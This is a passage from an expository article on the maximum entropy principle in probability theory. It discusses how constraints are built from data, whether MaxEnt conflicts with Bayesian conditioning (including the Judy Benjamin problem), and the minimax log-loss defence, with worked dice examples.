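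Constraints can also produce heavy tails. As Pressé and colleagues note, Benoit Mandelbrot showed in 1953 that MaxEnt gives a power law if the average of log k is fixed rather than the average of k. Maximising Shannon entropy with a suitable constraint on the tail also gives the curves that Tsallis entropy produces.

Every positive distribution maximises Shannon entropy under some constraint, so matching the data is no evidence that the constraint was the right one. Someone who has measured how often two quantities agree has a reason to use that number as a constraint. But fixing the average of log k only because the data follow a power law is curve fitting, as adjusting q would be.

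## Where do the constraints come from?

Every derivation so far starts from a constraint such as "the mean is 2.3". But people observe data, such as a record of throws, not expected values, so they have to turn the data into a constraint before they can apply MaxEnt. Nearly everyone does this with the constraint rule mentioned earlier, setting the expected value equal to the observed average.

Different rules for constructing constraints from the same data can lead MaxEnt to very different probabilities. In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, Uffink (1996) argued that Jaynes's justification of the usual rule is unsatisfactory and investigated several alternatives. Uffink also thought the choice of rule crucial to the question of whether MaxEnt conflicts with Bayesian conditioning.

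### Jaynes's argument for the rule

In the late 1970s, Jaynes defended the rule with a likelihood argument. Suppose that N independent throws of a die average a, and that the face with x spots has probability e^{λx}/Z, the form that MaxEnt gives. Since the throws are independent, the logarithm of the probability of the whole record is

N(λa − log Z)

The derivative of log Z with respect to λ is the expected value E, so the derivative of this expression is N(a − E), which is zero when E = a. The λ that makes the data most probable is therefore the one we get from MaxEnt when we use the average as the expected value.

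Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, called Jaynes's conclusion "doubly wrong", although Caticha is a defender of entropy methods. The first problem is that the argument leaves out what we believed about λ before seeing the data. If π(λ) is our prior density for λ, the most probable value satisfies

E = a + (1/N) · d log π(λ)/dλ

The correction vanishes as N grows, but it can be large in small samples. Suppose we think a die's adjacent faces probably differ in probability by no more than about 10 percent, and express this as a normal prior for λ with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. If 20 throws average 4.5, the most probable λ gives an expected value of only 3.87. With 2,000 throws, it gives 4.48.

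The second problem is that the exponential form already assumes that the average number of spots is the relevant quantity. Someone who has the full record also knows the average of the squares, the cubes and any other function of the spots. If the throws were a 4 and a 5, the average of the squares is 20.5. If we use that as the constraint instead of the average of 4.5, the probability of a six is 0.31 instead of 0.35. If we used every average, we'd reproduce the observed frequencies, and 4 and 5 would each get a probability of 1/2. Caticha concluded that data alone aren't enough to apply MaxEnt, because we also need a reason to single out one function.

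### Two throws or two million

MaxEnt doesn't use the number of throws, which also dropped out of Jaynes's argument. An average of 4.5 gives a six a probability of 0.347 whether it comes from two throws or two million. The answer is the same for a reported average of 4.5 from three throws, which is impossible. Porta Mana gives the example of a single throw that averages 3.5. A Bayesian calculation breaks down, as it should when the data are contradictory, but MaxEnt gives each face a probability of 1/6.

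Two throws that average 4.5 must be either a 3 and a 6 or a 4 and a 5. A fair die gives such a pair one time in nine, so the result is hardly evidence of bias. Two million throws with the same average would be overwhelming evidence.

The exchangeable models described earlier do take account of the difference. Their usual priors, the Dirichlet distributions, act like imaginary earlier throws in which each face came up K times. With K = 1, every set of long-run frequencies is equally likely at the start. K = 50 would suit a die from a reputable seller of gambling equipment, since it is probably close to fair.

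The average doesn't reveal how often each face came up, but it does give the total number of spots, 4.5N. The 6K imaginary throws add another 21K spots, so the expected number on the next throw is

(4.5N + 21K) / (N + 6K) = 3.5 + N / (N + 6K)

| Throws averaging 4.5 | MaxEnt with the constraint rule | K = 1 | K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.50 | 3.75 | 3.51 |
| 20 | 4.50 | 4.27 | 3.56 |
| 200 | 4.50 | 4.47 | 3.90 |
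| 2,000 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.37 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

The constraint rule is a good approximation when the real throws greatly outnumber the imaginary ones. The number of real throws needed depends on the prior, so people with different experience of dice can reasonably disagree about whether 200 are enough. Porta Mana likewise calls the rule's range of application "subjective".

Even two million throws determine only the expected value, and the rest of the distribution still depends on the prior. The probability of a six is then 0.342 with K = 1 and about 0.39 with K = 50, compared with 0.347 for MaxEnt.

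### Other ways to build a constraint

We could account for the sample size by requiring the expected value only to be near the average, say, within two standard errors. The standard error is the typical sampling error of an average, here about 1.71/√N, so with 20 throws the expected value could be anywhere from 3.74 to 5.26.

As with the tolerance in Wallis' game, MaxEnt picks the end of this range nearest to 3.5. With 20 throws it gives an expected value of 3.74 and a six a probability of 0.20, and with 200 throws it gives 4.26 and 0.30. With fewer than twelve throws the range includes 3.5, so MaxEnt gives a fair die. These results are more cautious than 0.347, but only because of an arbitrary choice of range. Three standard errors would give different numbers, and MaxEnt does not determine how wide the range should be. The rule also treats every expected value in the range as equally acceptable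 and every value just outside it as impossible, although the data support some values more than others.

A 2005 NASA paper, also called *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, keeps the uncertainty in a constraint's value instead of choosing one value. It represents a constraint estimated from a sample as a distribution that narrows as the sample grows. Each possible value gives its own MaxEnt probabilities, so these are uncertain too. For 200 throws of the die, the standard error of the average is about 0.11, calculated from the spread of the MaxEnt distribution, and the probability of a six becomes 0.347 give or take 0.024. For 20 throws, the margin on that probability is about 0.08. Giving this margin is more honest than giving 0.347 alone, but the estimate still centres on the observed average, so it has the same fault as the constraint rule when there are only two throws.

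We could also use the Bayesian expected value as the constraint, such as 3.56 for 20 throws with K = 50. But the Bayesian calculation already gives a probability for every face, so it is hard to see why we would discard those and calculate new ones with MaxEnt.

### The most probable die

In *Dice, entropy, and likelihood* (1985), the physicist Roy Frieden compared the MaxEnt solution for Jaynes's die with two standard Bayesian estimates: the most probable set of long-run frequencies given the data, and the average of all possible sets, weighted by their probabilities. He reported that both estimates differ radically from the MaxEnt solution and are much more probable.

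Two throws are enough to see how this can happen. Suppose every set of long-run frequencies was equally likely beforehand. The probability that two throws total 9 is 2(p_3p_6 + p_4p_5). This is greatest, at 1/2, if the die shows only 4s and 5s in equal shares, or only 3s and 6s in equal shares. A die with the MaxEnt probabilities gives that total only 16 percent of the time. After a total of 9, the two-faced dice are therefore the most probable, and each is about three times as probable as the MaxEnt die, which can show all six faces.

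But nobody should bet on the next throw as if four of the faces were impossible. The most probable set of frequencies is a single point among very many, and most of the probability lies elsewhere. For predicting the next throw, we should use the weighted average, which is

(0.125, 0.125, 0.1875, 0.1875, 0.1875, 0.1875)

This is also very different from MaxEnt's (0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240, 0.347), but in the opposite direction, because it is much closer to a fair die.

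With a very large number of throws, the same prior leads to a weighted average of about

(0.062, 0.078, 0.103, 0.153, 0.261, 0.342)

No face's probability differs from its MaxEnt value by more than about two percentage points. The gap between a Bayesian answer and the MaxEnt answer therefore depends on the prior, the number of throws and which of the two estimates we report.

In a short reply the following year, *Comment on "Dice, entropy, and likelihood"*, Bruce Musicus (1986) proposed an interpretation of Frieden's results that he thought better explained how the three estimates are related. The claim that one answer is "more probable" needs care, because Frieden compared how probable different dice are, while Jaynes meant the solution to concern only a single throw. This distinction is a fair defence of MaxEnt against being judged as an estimate of the die's frequencies, but it does not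 justify the constraint rule, because the probabilities for the next throw should depend on whether the data come from two throws or two million.

### A die from a novelty shop

Neapolitan and Jiang (2014), in *A Note of Caution on Maximizing Entropy*, gave an example in which MaxEnt looks doubtful to them even though the average comes from many throws. A three-sided die, marked 1, 2 and 3, comes from a novelty shop, so we have no reason to think it is fair. A friend throws it many times and tells us only that the average was 2.

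MaxEnt gives each side 1/3, since equal probabilities already have a mean of 2. Neapolitan and Jiang instead treated all the distributions that fit as equally probable. A mean of 2 requires p_1 = p_3, so p_1 can be anything from 0 to 0.5 and p_2 anything from 0 to 1. Averaging over these possibilities gives

(0.25, 0.50, 0.25)

They found this intuitively appealing because 2 could have a probability as high as 1, while 1 and 3 can each have a probability of at most 1/2. They supported it with a Bayesian calculation in which every set of counts with an average of 2 is equally probable. As the number of throws grows, the probability of a 2 on the next throw approaches 1/2.

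Miller and Soleimani (2015), in *On an Objective Basis for the Maximum Entropy Principle*, answered by counting sequences. With 1,000 throws, the frequencies (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) can arise in more than 10²⁴ times as many ways as (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). They said the argument's only real assumption is that all sequences are equally probable, and objected that Neapolitan and Jiang had no evidence that all distributions are equally probable.

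That objection applies to both sides. Treating all sequences as equally probable amounts to assuming a fair die. If we instead start by treating every set of long-run frequencies as equally likely, every set of counts is equally probable. More sequences produce (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), but each is less probable, which exactly cancels the factor of 10²⁴. Miller and Soleimani's number is therefore evidence for MaxEnt only if we already think the die is fair, or very nearly fair.

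They also argued that equally probable counts are incompatible with a large number of throws, because the law of large numbers makes the frequencies settle near the true probabilities. This is right for any particular die, but we don't know which die we have, and that uncertainty can leave every set of counts equally probable however many throws there are.

The objection does expose a weakness in the Bayesian calculation. Neapolitan and Jiang stated the calculation for any Dirichlet prior, but only K = 1 makes all counts equally probable. After a very long run of throws averaging 2, the probability of a 2 is K/(3K − 1), which is 0.5 with K = 1, 0.4 with K = 2 and 0.336 with K = 50. A person who was already confident that the die was nearly fair therefore gets almost the MaxEnt answer.

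Neapolitan and Jiang accepted this dependence on background knowledge. They recommended MaxEnt for a die from a reputable shop and their own solution for the novelty die. That is sensible, but whether to use MaxEnt's answer then depends on a fact about the shop, even though the constraint is the same in both cases.

More data would settle the matter. In 1,000 throws averaging 2, a fair die shows about 333 twos, give or take 15, and a die with frequencies (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) shows about 500. Miller and Soleimani point out that MaxEnt gives (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) if we add the constraint that the expected square is 4.5. The friend could have reported the average square too, but only someone who suspected that 2 was special would think to ask for it.

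### When an expected value is really known

A defender of MaxEnt can concede most of this. In the best version of the defence, the rule takes expected values as input, and an average of observations is a different kind of information. Sampling error is handled in another part of the calculation. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* takes this approach, with observations entering through the likelihood and expected values restricting the prior.

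Caticha classifies constraints by what we know about a quantity:

| | We know its expected value | We don't know its expected value |
|---|---|---|
| **We know it is relevant** | Use it as a constraint | Use it as a constraint, but leave the value open and infer it from data |
| **We don't know whether it is relevant** | Use it, with no guarantee that the predictions will be good | Don't use it |

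Maximum entropy predictions are reliable only if the constraints include everything that matters to the question. The expected energy of a gas is enough to work out its temperature, but not to say where a particular molecule is.

For a die, this approach would treat the expected number of spots as an unknown, use MaxEnt only to obtain the exponential form, and then estimate λ with Bayes' theorem. Two throws would barely change our opinion of λ, while two million would determine it almost exactly. This accounts for the sample size, but it uses MaxEnt for much less than Jaynes did. We also need a reason to believe that only the average number of spots is relevant. For Wolf's die, the hollow pips were a reason to think the average mattered, but the uneven cut showed that it was not enough.

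The clearest real cases come from physics. Caticha argues that the relevant quantity for a system in thermal equilibrium is the expected energy rather than, say, the expected square of the energy. Nobody knows the value of the expected energy, but the exponential form holds whatever the value is, and a thermometer measures the missing parameter. Sampling error hardly matters because the number of molecules is enormous.

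A very large sample of other instances comes close to justifying a constraint. Wolf's average of 3.598 has a standard error of about 0.012, and shifting the average by that much changes the MaxEnt probability of a six by only 0.002. Jaynes's crystal, where a function of the atoms' positions had averaged 0.3 over many earlier instances, is similar if there were enough of those instances. In both cases the law of large numbers, rather than the constraint rule, justifies using the sample average as the expectation.

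Many statistical applications don't meet the condition. Miller and Soleimani, who defend MaxEnt, list the treatment of inaccurate constraints as an open problem. Users normally substitute sample averages for the true expectations, and if the sample is too small, the resulting distribution fits chance features of the sample. Relaxing the constraints helps, but a single model may combine constraints that rest on very different amounts of data. For example, the average number of spots is estimated from every throw, but the probability of a six among throws of 3 or more is estimated only from those throws. Miller and Soleimani also describe the choice of constraints as unsolved, especially in problems with many variables and no expert to say which ones matter.

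Jaynes held that MaxEnt also covers situations where repeated trials make no sense, and there the constraint rule wouldn't be needed. Porta Mana looked for an example in Jaynes's writings and found none without repeated observations of some kind. We could imagine adopting an expected value that a trusted expert gives us directly, but we'd then have to ask how the expert arrived at it and whether they had told us everything else they knew.

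The mean of 2.3 in the three-value problem is stipulated. If it were the average of ten observations, someone who began with every set of long-run frequencies equally likely would expect a mean of 2.23 on the next trial. They would give the values 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of about 0.192, 0.385 and 0.423, instead of the maximum entropy probabilities of 0.195, 0.310 and 0.495. They would still think 3 the most probable value, but only slightly more probable than 2.

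## Does maximum entropy agree with Bayesian conditioning?

Bayesians respond to new information by conditioning. When they learn that an event E has happened, they rule out every possibility outside E and scale up the remaining probabilities in proportion until they add up to 1. MaxEnt is also a rule for using new information, so we can check whether the two rules ever give different probabilities from the same information.

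### News that an event occurred

We can write the news that E happened as a constraint, p(E) = 1. Let q be the starting distribution and q_E the result of conditioning q on E. Inside E, each q_i equals q(E) times the corresponding probability in q_E, so for any p that satisfies the constraint

D(p‖q) = D(p‖q_E) − log q(E)

The last term doesn't depend on p, and D(p‖q_E) is zero only when p is q_E. The distribution with the least relative entropy from q is therefore q_E, the conditioned one. If we start with probability 1/3 for each of the values 1, 2 and 3 and learn that the value isn't 1, both rules give (0, 1/2, 1/2).

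The agreement extends to uncertain evidence. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey considered observations by candlelight, which may raise the probability of an event without making it certain. Jeffrey's rule changes the total probability of each group of outcomes and keeps the proportions within each group. Minimising relative entropy with the new totals as constraints gives the same result.

In 1980 P. M. Williams presented the principle of minimum information as the general rule for changing probabilities, with conditioning as a special case. Van Fraassen (1981), in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, counted its agreement with conditioning as a reason to believe the principle. Giffin's thesis *Maximum Entropy* applied the idea to Bayes' theorem by starting with a joint distribution over hypotheses and possible data, then adding the constraint that the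 data are the ones observed. Minimising relative entropy then gives each hypothesis its Bayesian probability. *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* lists Seidenfeld and Skyrms among those who instead take Bayes' theorem as fundamental and MaxEnt as the special case.

### When an old constraint is still in force

Suppose we choose our probabilities by maximising entropy under a constraint, and then learn that an event has occurred. Seidenfeld (1986) proved that maximising entropy again, under both the old constraint and the new fact, gives the same distribution as conditioning on the event only if the conditioned distribution still satisfies the old constraint.

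Seidenfeld's example is a die with an expected value of 3.5. MaxEnt gives each face 1/6, and then we learn that the roll was odd. Conditioning gives 1, 3 and 5 a probability of 1/3 each, which lowers the expected value to 3. If we keep the constraint of 3.5 and maximise entropy over the odd faces, we get

(0.216, 0.318, 0.466)

The same thing happens in the three-value problem if we learn that the value isn't 2. Conditioning the MaxEnt answer gives probabilities of 0.282 for 1 and 0.718 for 3, with a mean of 2.435. Keeping the mean at 2.3 instead gives 0.35 and 0.65.

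The conflict comes from keeping the expected value of 3.5, which described the roll before we knew it was odd. A die that averages 3.5 over all its rolls needn't average 3.5 over its odd ones, so we have no reason to keep the old figure. If we drop it and minimise relative entropy from our current probabilities, each odd number gets probability 1/3, as it does under conditioning.

The order in which we learn things matters for the same reason. If we first learn that the roll is odd, and then hear from someone who also knows this that the expected value is 3.5, the probabilities of 1, 3 and 5 should be (0.216, 0.318, 0.466). Giffin's thesis calls such constraints non-commuting and discusses when to process them one after another and when together. The mathematics doesn't settle this, because the person using the rule has to know which constraints still hold.

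### Probabilities that can only fall

In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony raised a problem that dropping an old constraint doesn't solve. Suppose you know you'll soon learn which of several things is true. If you plan to condition on what you learn, your probabilities today must equal the average of the probabilities you might have later, weighted by how likely you are to end up with each.

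Suppose that in the three-value problem you have no information yet, but somebody is going to tell you the mean, m. MaxEnt gives the value 2 a probability of 1/3 now. Once you know m, the formula we derived earlier for p_2 gives 1/3 if m = 2 and less otherwise. If you update by conditioning, your current probability must equal the average of your possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely you think each mean is. That average can be 1/3 only if all the weight is on m = 2, so MaxEnt agrees with conditioning only if you were certain in advance that the mean would be 2.

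A bookmaker could profit from this. Suppose you know that the mean is either 1.7 or 2.3. Today you think a ticket that pays $100 if the value is 2 is worth $33.33, so you buy it at that price. Tomorrow you learn the mean, and in either case the ticket's MaxEnt value is $31.04, so you sell it back at that price and lose $2.29. Skyrms (1993) credits the philosopher David Lewis with the general result that only conditioning protects a person who follows a fixed policy from losses of this kind.

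A Bayesian who starts with every set of long-run frequencies equally likely doesn't have this problem. After learning that the long-run mean is m, they give the value 2 a probability of (1 − |m − 2|)/2, which is 0.5 if the mean is 2, 0.35 if it is 2.3 and 0 if it is 3. The probability rises above 1/3 for means close to 2 and falls below it for the others, and its average over the possible means is exactly 1/3.

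Friedman and Shimony's argument needed one possible value to equal the unweighted average, as 2 does here. A die doesn't meet this condition, because its average is 3.5, but *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities* (Shimony, 1973) extended the proof to any three or more distinct values. After we learn the mean, a face with x spots has probability e^{λx}/Z. Before then we don't know λ, so we average this expression over the possible values of λ. Unless λ is certain to be zero, the average is a curve in x that bends upwards. A horizontal line can cross such a curve at most twice, so the average can't be 1/6 for all six faces.

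### Is certainty about the mean reasonable?

Some defenders of Jaynes accepted the conclusion. Shimony reports that Hobson argued that if the data don't link one throw to another, we should be certain that the long-run average will be 3.5. On this view, if the die turns out to be loaded, the prediction was wrong because the data were incomplete.

Shimony answered with the example of a real die. Suppose we know only that it is a cube with faces numbered from 1 to 6. Its centre of mass must be somewhere inside it, and if it is well off centre, the average won't be 3.5. To be certain of 3.5, we'd have to give probability zero to almost every possible position of the centre of mass. Someone who admits to ignorance about the die can't do that. This is a decisive objection to Hobson's answer, which amounts to the position of Jaynes's poorly informed robot, which learns nothing about the next throw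 from earlier ones.

Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, held that the results were in fact consistent with Bayes' theorem. They said that "the expected value is 3.5" and "I have no reason to prefer any face" lead to the same distribution because the two statements are equivalent. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, pointed out that they are equivalent only if we already accept MaxEnt. Someone who has measured a mean of 3.5 knows something that someone with no information about the die doesn't.

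Gage and Hestenes argued that the ignorant person's equal probabilities already imply an expected value of 3.5. This is true, but Friedman distinguished having that expected value from being certain that no evidence will change it. If having an expected value made a person certain of it in this way, nobody could ever learn a different mean.

Friedman also tried replacing the exact mean with a range. This doesn't help, because MaxEnt picks the mean in the range closest to the unweighted average. In the three-value problem, p_2 stays at 1/3 if the range includes 2 and falls if it doesn't, so it still can't rise.

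### Judy Benjamin

Van Fraassen's example comes from the film *Private Benjamin*, in which Judy Benjamin and her patrol get lost during army war games. Her own side, the Blue Army, holds half of the area and the Red Army holds the other half. Each half has a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area, and Judy thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four. Just before her radio goes dead, an officer tells her that he doesn't know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, the probability is 3/4 that she is in its Headquarters area.

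The message is about where she would be within Red territory. Most people would say it gives her no information about whether she is in Red or Blue territory, so her probability for Blue should stay at 1/2, but MaxEnt raises it above 1/2.

To see why, let r be her new probability of being in Red. The message divides r between the two Red areas in the ratio 3 to 1, and nothing changes the even division of Blue. The relative entropy from her starting probabilities has two parts. One comes from moving r away from 1/2. The other comes from the uneven division within Red, and it counts only in proportion to r:

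D = log 2 + r log r + (1 − r) log(1 − r) + r·d

Here d is the relative entropy of (3/4, 1/4) from (1/2, 1/2), which is 0.131. Setting the derivative to zero gives

r/(1 − r) = e^{−d} = 0.877

So r is 0.467, and her probabilities for the Red Second Company area, the Red Headquarters area and Blue territory are 0.117, 0.351 and 0.533. MaxEnt makes Red less probable because this reduces the effect of the uneven division.

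| Probability the officer gives for Headquarters, if she is in Red | MaxEnt probability of Blue |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.500 |
| 3/4 | 0.533 |
| 7/8 | 0.578 |
| 1 | 0.667 |

A probability of 1/4 has the same effect as 3/4, so any value other than 1/2 makes Judy more confident that she is among friends. Van Fraassen joked that this might be wishful thinking about the danger of being near the enemy's headquarters.

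The example resembles Friedman and Shimony's. If Judy knows that the officer will give her a probability of this kind, and that any figure except 1/2 will raise her probability for Blue, she should raise it before the radio call.

### Is the rise in Blue a mistake?

Williams offered a partial defence, which van Fraassen reported in a late footnote. If the officer says the probability is 1, Judy learns that she is not in the Red Second Company area. Conditioning on that leaves three equally probable areas, two of them Blue, so Blue gets 2/3, as it does under MaxEnt. A rule that kept Blue at 1/2 for every figure below 1 would have to jump to 2/3 at 1, and it seems odd that the difference between 0.999 and 1 should matter so much. Van Fraassen thought this might be the start of the justification the principle needed.

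Counting also supports a rise in Blue's probability. If we play Wallis' game with four equal boxes and keep only results with a 3 to 1 ratio between the two Red boxes, each extra unit in Red makes that ratio harder to achieve, so the accepted results tend to have fewer units in Red. With many units, Blue's share approaches 0.533. We could instead divide the map into small, equal plots and give equal probability to every selection that has three times as many plots from Red Headquarters as from Red Second Company. As the plots get smaller, Blue's average share approaches about 0.55. This differs from the MaxEnt value but, like it, is above 1/2 and reaches 2/3 in the extreme case.

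These arguments show that the MaxEnt answer isn't arbitrary, but they don't take into account why the officer sent that message. Williams's defence assumes that being told "you're not in the Second Company area" is the same as learning that fact, which isn't always true.

### Modelling the message

The Monty Hall puzzle shows the difference. A car is behind one of three doors, and you pick door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and shows you a goat. If you condition only on "the car isn't behind door 3", doors 1 and 2 each get 1/2. But the host had to open door 3 if the car was behind door 2, and could have opened either door 2 or door 3 if it was behind door 1. If he would have chosen between them at random, he was twice as likely to open door 3 with the car behind door 2 as with it behind door 1, so door 2 gets 2/3.

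Grünwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, call the list of doors in the Monty Hall problem the naive space. The sophisticated space also includes what the host would say in each case. Conditioning in the naive space is correct only if the message is equally probable under every possibility it leaves open, a condition statisticians call coarsening at random. So ordinary conditioning can also go wrong when we leave out how the message came about, which weakens the complaint that only MaxEnt has paradoxes.

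The same analysis applies to Judy. Suppose the officer would send the 3/4 message 15 percent of the time if Judy were in the Red Headquarters area, 5 percent if she were in the Red Second Company area, and 10 percent if she were in Blue. Conditioning on the message then gives the two Red areas probabilities of 0.375 and 0.125, consistent with the officer's message, and leaves Blue at 1/2. Grünwald and Halpern report that a model by Grove and Halpern also leaves each Blue area at 1/4. If the 10 percent were 11.4 percent, conditioning would give Blue 0.533 instead.

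So there is a model of the officer that makes the MaxEnt answer right for this message, but it is harder to find one that works for every message. Suppose the officer always says either 3/4 or 1/4, and each is equally likely if Judy is in Red. For MaxEnt to be right about both, each message would have to be 1.14 times as probable in Blue as in Red, or 57 percent. The two probabilities would then add up to more than 100 percent, which is impossible because the officer sends only one message. Seidenfeld proved that MaxEnt fails in this way in general when the messages are conditional probabilities. MaxEnt could be right about both messages if the officer could also send one that lowers the probability of Blue, such as "you're probably in Red".

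Grünwald and Halpern found a similar clash in simpler cases. Suppose a report will give the chance of heads for each of two coins, either 0.7 for both or 0.3 for both, with equal probability. MaxEnt treats the coins as independent after either report, so the probability of two heads becomes 0.49 or 0.09, which average 0.29. Under conditioning, that average would equal the starting probability, but MaxEnt starts at 0.25. Starting at 0.29 doesn't help, because it makes the coins correlated, and the correlation carries over into the later probabilities, which then average 0.32. They proved that with two possible reports of this kind, no starting distribution that leaves every combination possible can make MaxEnt match conditioning for both reports, except in special cases that reduce to Jeffrey's rule.

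The theorem covers only two possible reports, and adding more can restore the agreement. If the figures for the two coins are unrelated, there are four equally probable reports. MaxEnt's probabilities for two heads are 0.49, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.09, which average exactly 0.25. MaxEnt is right in this case because the reports contain no hidden link between the coins.

Modelling the message removes all these conflicts in principle, because we can then condition on an event and need no separate rule. But the model can be hard to build. Judy would have to list everything the officer might have said and how probable each message was in each area, and before the call she wouldn't have known what kind of message to expect. Grünwald and Halpern suggest that ignoring the extra information sometimes works better than MaxEnt. That would keep Judy's probability for Blue at 1/2, but it would also keep her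 probability for the Red Headquarters area at 1/4, contrary to what the officer told her.

*Superconditioning* (2024) represents changes of belief as conditioning in a more detailed probability space. Conditioning in such a space can reproduce any single MaxEnt revision, but the revisions for the other possible outcomes then can't all follow MaxEnt. For example, suppose someone gives the values 1, 2 and 3 probability 1/3 each, and a bell rings with probability 0.394 if the value is 1, 0.627 if it is 2 and 1 if it is 3. If they hear the bell, conditioning gives (0.195, 0.310, 0.495), which is also the MaxEnt answer for a mean of 2.3. If the bell doesn't ring, conditioning gives (0.619, 0.381, 0), which isn't the MaxEnt answer for any mean.

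### Constraints are not events

Jaynes gave a more basic reply in a 1979 passage quoted in *Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*. He argued that we can't use Bayes' theorem to condition on a statement such as "the expected value is 2.3", because it describes a probability distribution and "is not a statement about any event". An observed average of many throws is an event, so we can condition on it in the larger space of sequences of throws.

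This reply works well where the mean comes from a sample. Suppose every sequence of ten draws is equally probable, and we learn their average. The probability that a particular one of those draws was a 2 is 0.351 if the average is 2 and 0.328 if it is 2.3. This probability can be above or below 1/3, and its expected value over all the possible averages is exactly 1/3, as it must be. With more draws, these probabilities approach the MaxEnt values, and the average becomes more and more likely to be close to 2. So the clash disappears for draws in the sample, but only for someone who holds the belief that Shimony found unreasonable.

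It works less well for Judy and for the person with the $100 ticket. An expected value may not be an event, but hearing it from somebody is. A person can assign probabilities beforehand to what they will hear, which is all the averaging argument needs. To escape this argument, Jaynes would have to say that nobody can assign probabilities to the constraints they might receive. This may be true when the news is a complete surprise, but not when someone is waiting for a phone call about the mean.

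### Supposing and learning

Skyrms (1987), in *Updating, supposing, and maxent*, thought that the dispute had confused changing our beliefs when we learn something with supposing that the chances were different and working out what would follow. MaxEnt fails by the standards for learning, because its revised probabilities don't average out to the original ones, but Skyrms thought it a reasonable rule for supposing.

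Suppose we are sure that a die is fair, and ask what the chances of its faces would be if it averaged 4.5. MaxEnt gives a six a probability of 0.347. We haven't learned that the die averages 4.5, and we don't believe it, so our present probability for a six needn't be an average of the answers to such questions. This removes Friedman and Shimony's conflict, and also Judy's if she only asks herself what the chances would be if the odds between the Red areas were 3 to 1.

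The drawback of Skyrms's distinction is that MaxEnt no longer determines what we should believe. Judy did receive a message, and people who use the rule normally have information they take to be true. Someone who has learned that the mean is 2.3 wants probabilities to act on, and under Skyrms's distinction those come from conditioning.

### Trusting the informant

Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, defended Judy differently. On this account, she uses MaxEnt because she charitably assumes that the officer's report leaves out nothing relevant, not because she is trying to be as uncertain as possible. This explains why her answer can differ from the one that the principle of indifference suggests.

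Charity is a sensible way to read many reports. If a doctor gives us a patient's average blood pressure, we usually assume that the doctor would have mentioned anything else that mattered. But this assumption is about how the informant chooses what to say, so it belongs in a model of the message, and a model that works for every message the officer might send runs into the problem of the two 57 percent chances. We would also find it hard to be confident that the officer had finished, since the radio died right after that sentence. Charity can make 0.533 a reasonable response to one report from a trusted source, but it doesn't make MaxEnt safe as a policy for every such report.

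### Using the rule once

There is a way to keep MaxEnt and never contradict conditioning, but it means giving up the equal probabilities at the start. Suppose again that you'll learn that the mean is 1.7 or 2.3, and you think these equally likely. Apply MaxEnt once, to the combined list of values and messages, with the constraint that each message is accurate. Given either message, the probabilities of the values are the MaxEnt ones for that mean. Your probabilities today are therefore the average of the two:

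(0.345, 0.310, 0.345)

When the message arrives, you condition on it. If the mean is 2.3, your probabilities become (0.195, 0.310, 0.495), and the ticket is worth $31.04, the same as before the message.

Applying MaxEnt a second time would then be a mistake. If you started from (0.345, 0.310, 0.345) and minimised relative entropy under a mean of 2.3, the probability of a 2 would fall again, to 0.290, and the bookmaker could exploit you again. Using MaxEnt only for the initial probabilities is close to what Jaynes wanted in 1968, when it supplied them for the crystal and Bayes' theorem updated them.

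It also requires you to know which means you might hear and how probable each one is, which MaxEnt was supposed to make unnecessary. The rule doesn't give you those probabilities unless you also apply the principle of indifference to the messages. If you think you might hear a mean other than 2, your probability for the value 2 should already be below 1/3, although you know nothing yet about the quantity except its three possible values.

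## Is maximum entropy the best guess for someone who must act?

Someone who has to commit to probabilities today may care less about whether MaxEnt agrees with conditioning than about being badly wrong. One defence of the rule, which relies on neither counting nor consistency, is that it limits the damage when the truth is as unfavourable as the information allows. The mathematician Flemming Topsøe published this result in 1979. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, extended it to other ways of measuring damage and remarked that Topsøe's result had attracted little attention.

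### A game against the worst truth

Damage here means logarithmic loss. You announce a distribution q, one of the outcomes happens, and your loss is −log q_i, where q_i is the probability you gave that outcome. The loss is 0 if you gave it a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 4.61 for 0.01, and infinite for 0.

Doyle's *Why maximize entropy?* (1982) describes the result as a game against God. God tells us the constraints, and we announce a distribution. God then picks any distribution that fits the constraints as the true one, and somebody impartial draws an outcome from it. We want the announcement with the smallest expected loss when God makes the most damaging choice.

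Suppose we announce the MaxEnt distribution p for a known mean m. If the value is x_i, our loss is −log p_i = log Z − λx_i. As in the proof that p has the greatest entropy, the average of this loss depends only on the mean of the true distribution, and every permitted distribution has mean m. So the expected loss is always log Z − λm, which equals H(p).

Now suppose we announce some other distribution q. God can pick p as the truth, and our expected loss is then

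−Σ p_i log q_i = H(p) + D(p‖q)

This is more than H(p), because D(p‖q) is positive unless q is p. Every other announcement therefore has a higher worst-case expected loss than MaxEnt. The table shows this for the three-value problem. The permitted distributions can give the value 2 any probability from 0 to 0.7, and the expected loss changes linearly with that probability, so the worst case is always at one end of the range.

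| Announced distribution | Loss if 2 never happens | Loss if MaxEnt is the truth | Loss if 2 has probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt (0.195, 0.310, 0.495) | 1.030 | 1.030 | 1.030 |
| Midpoint (0.175, 0.350, 0.475) | 1.094 | 1.034 | 0.958 |
| (0.250, 0.200, 0.550) | 0.874 | 1.065 | 1.306 |
| Even (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.099 |

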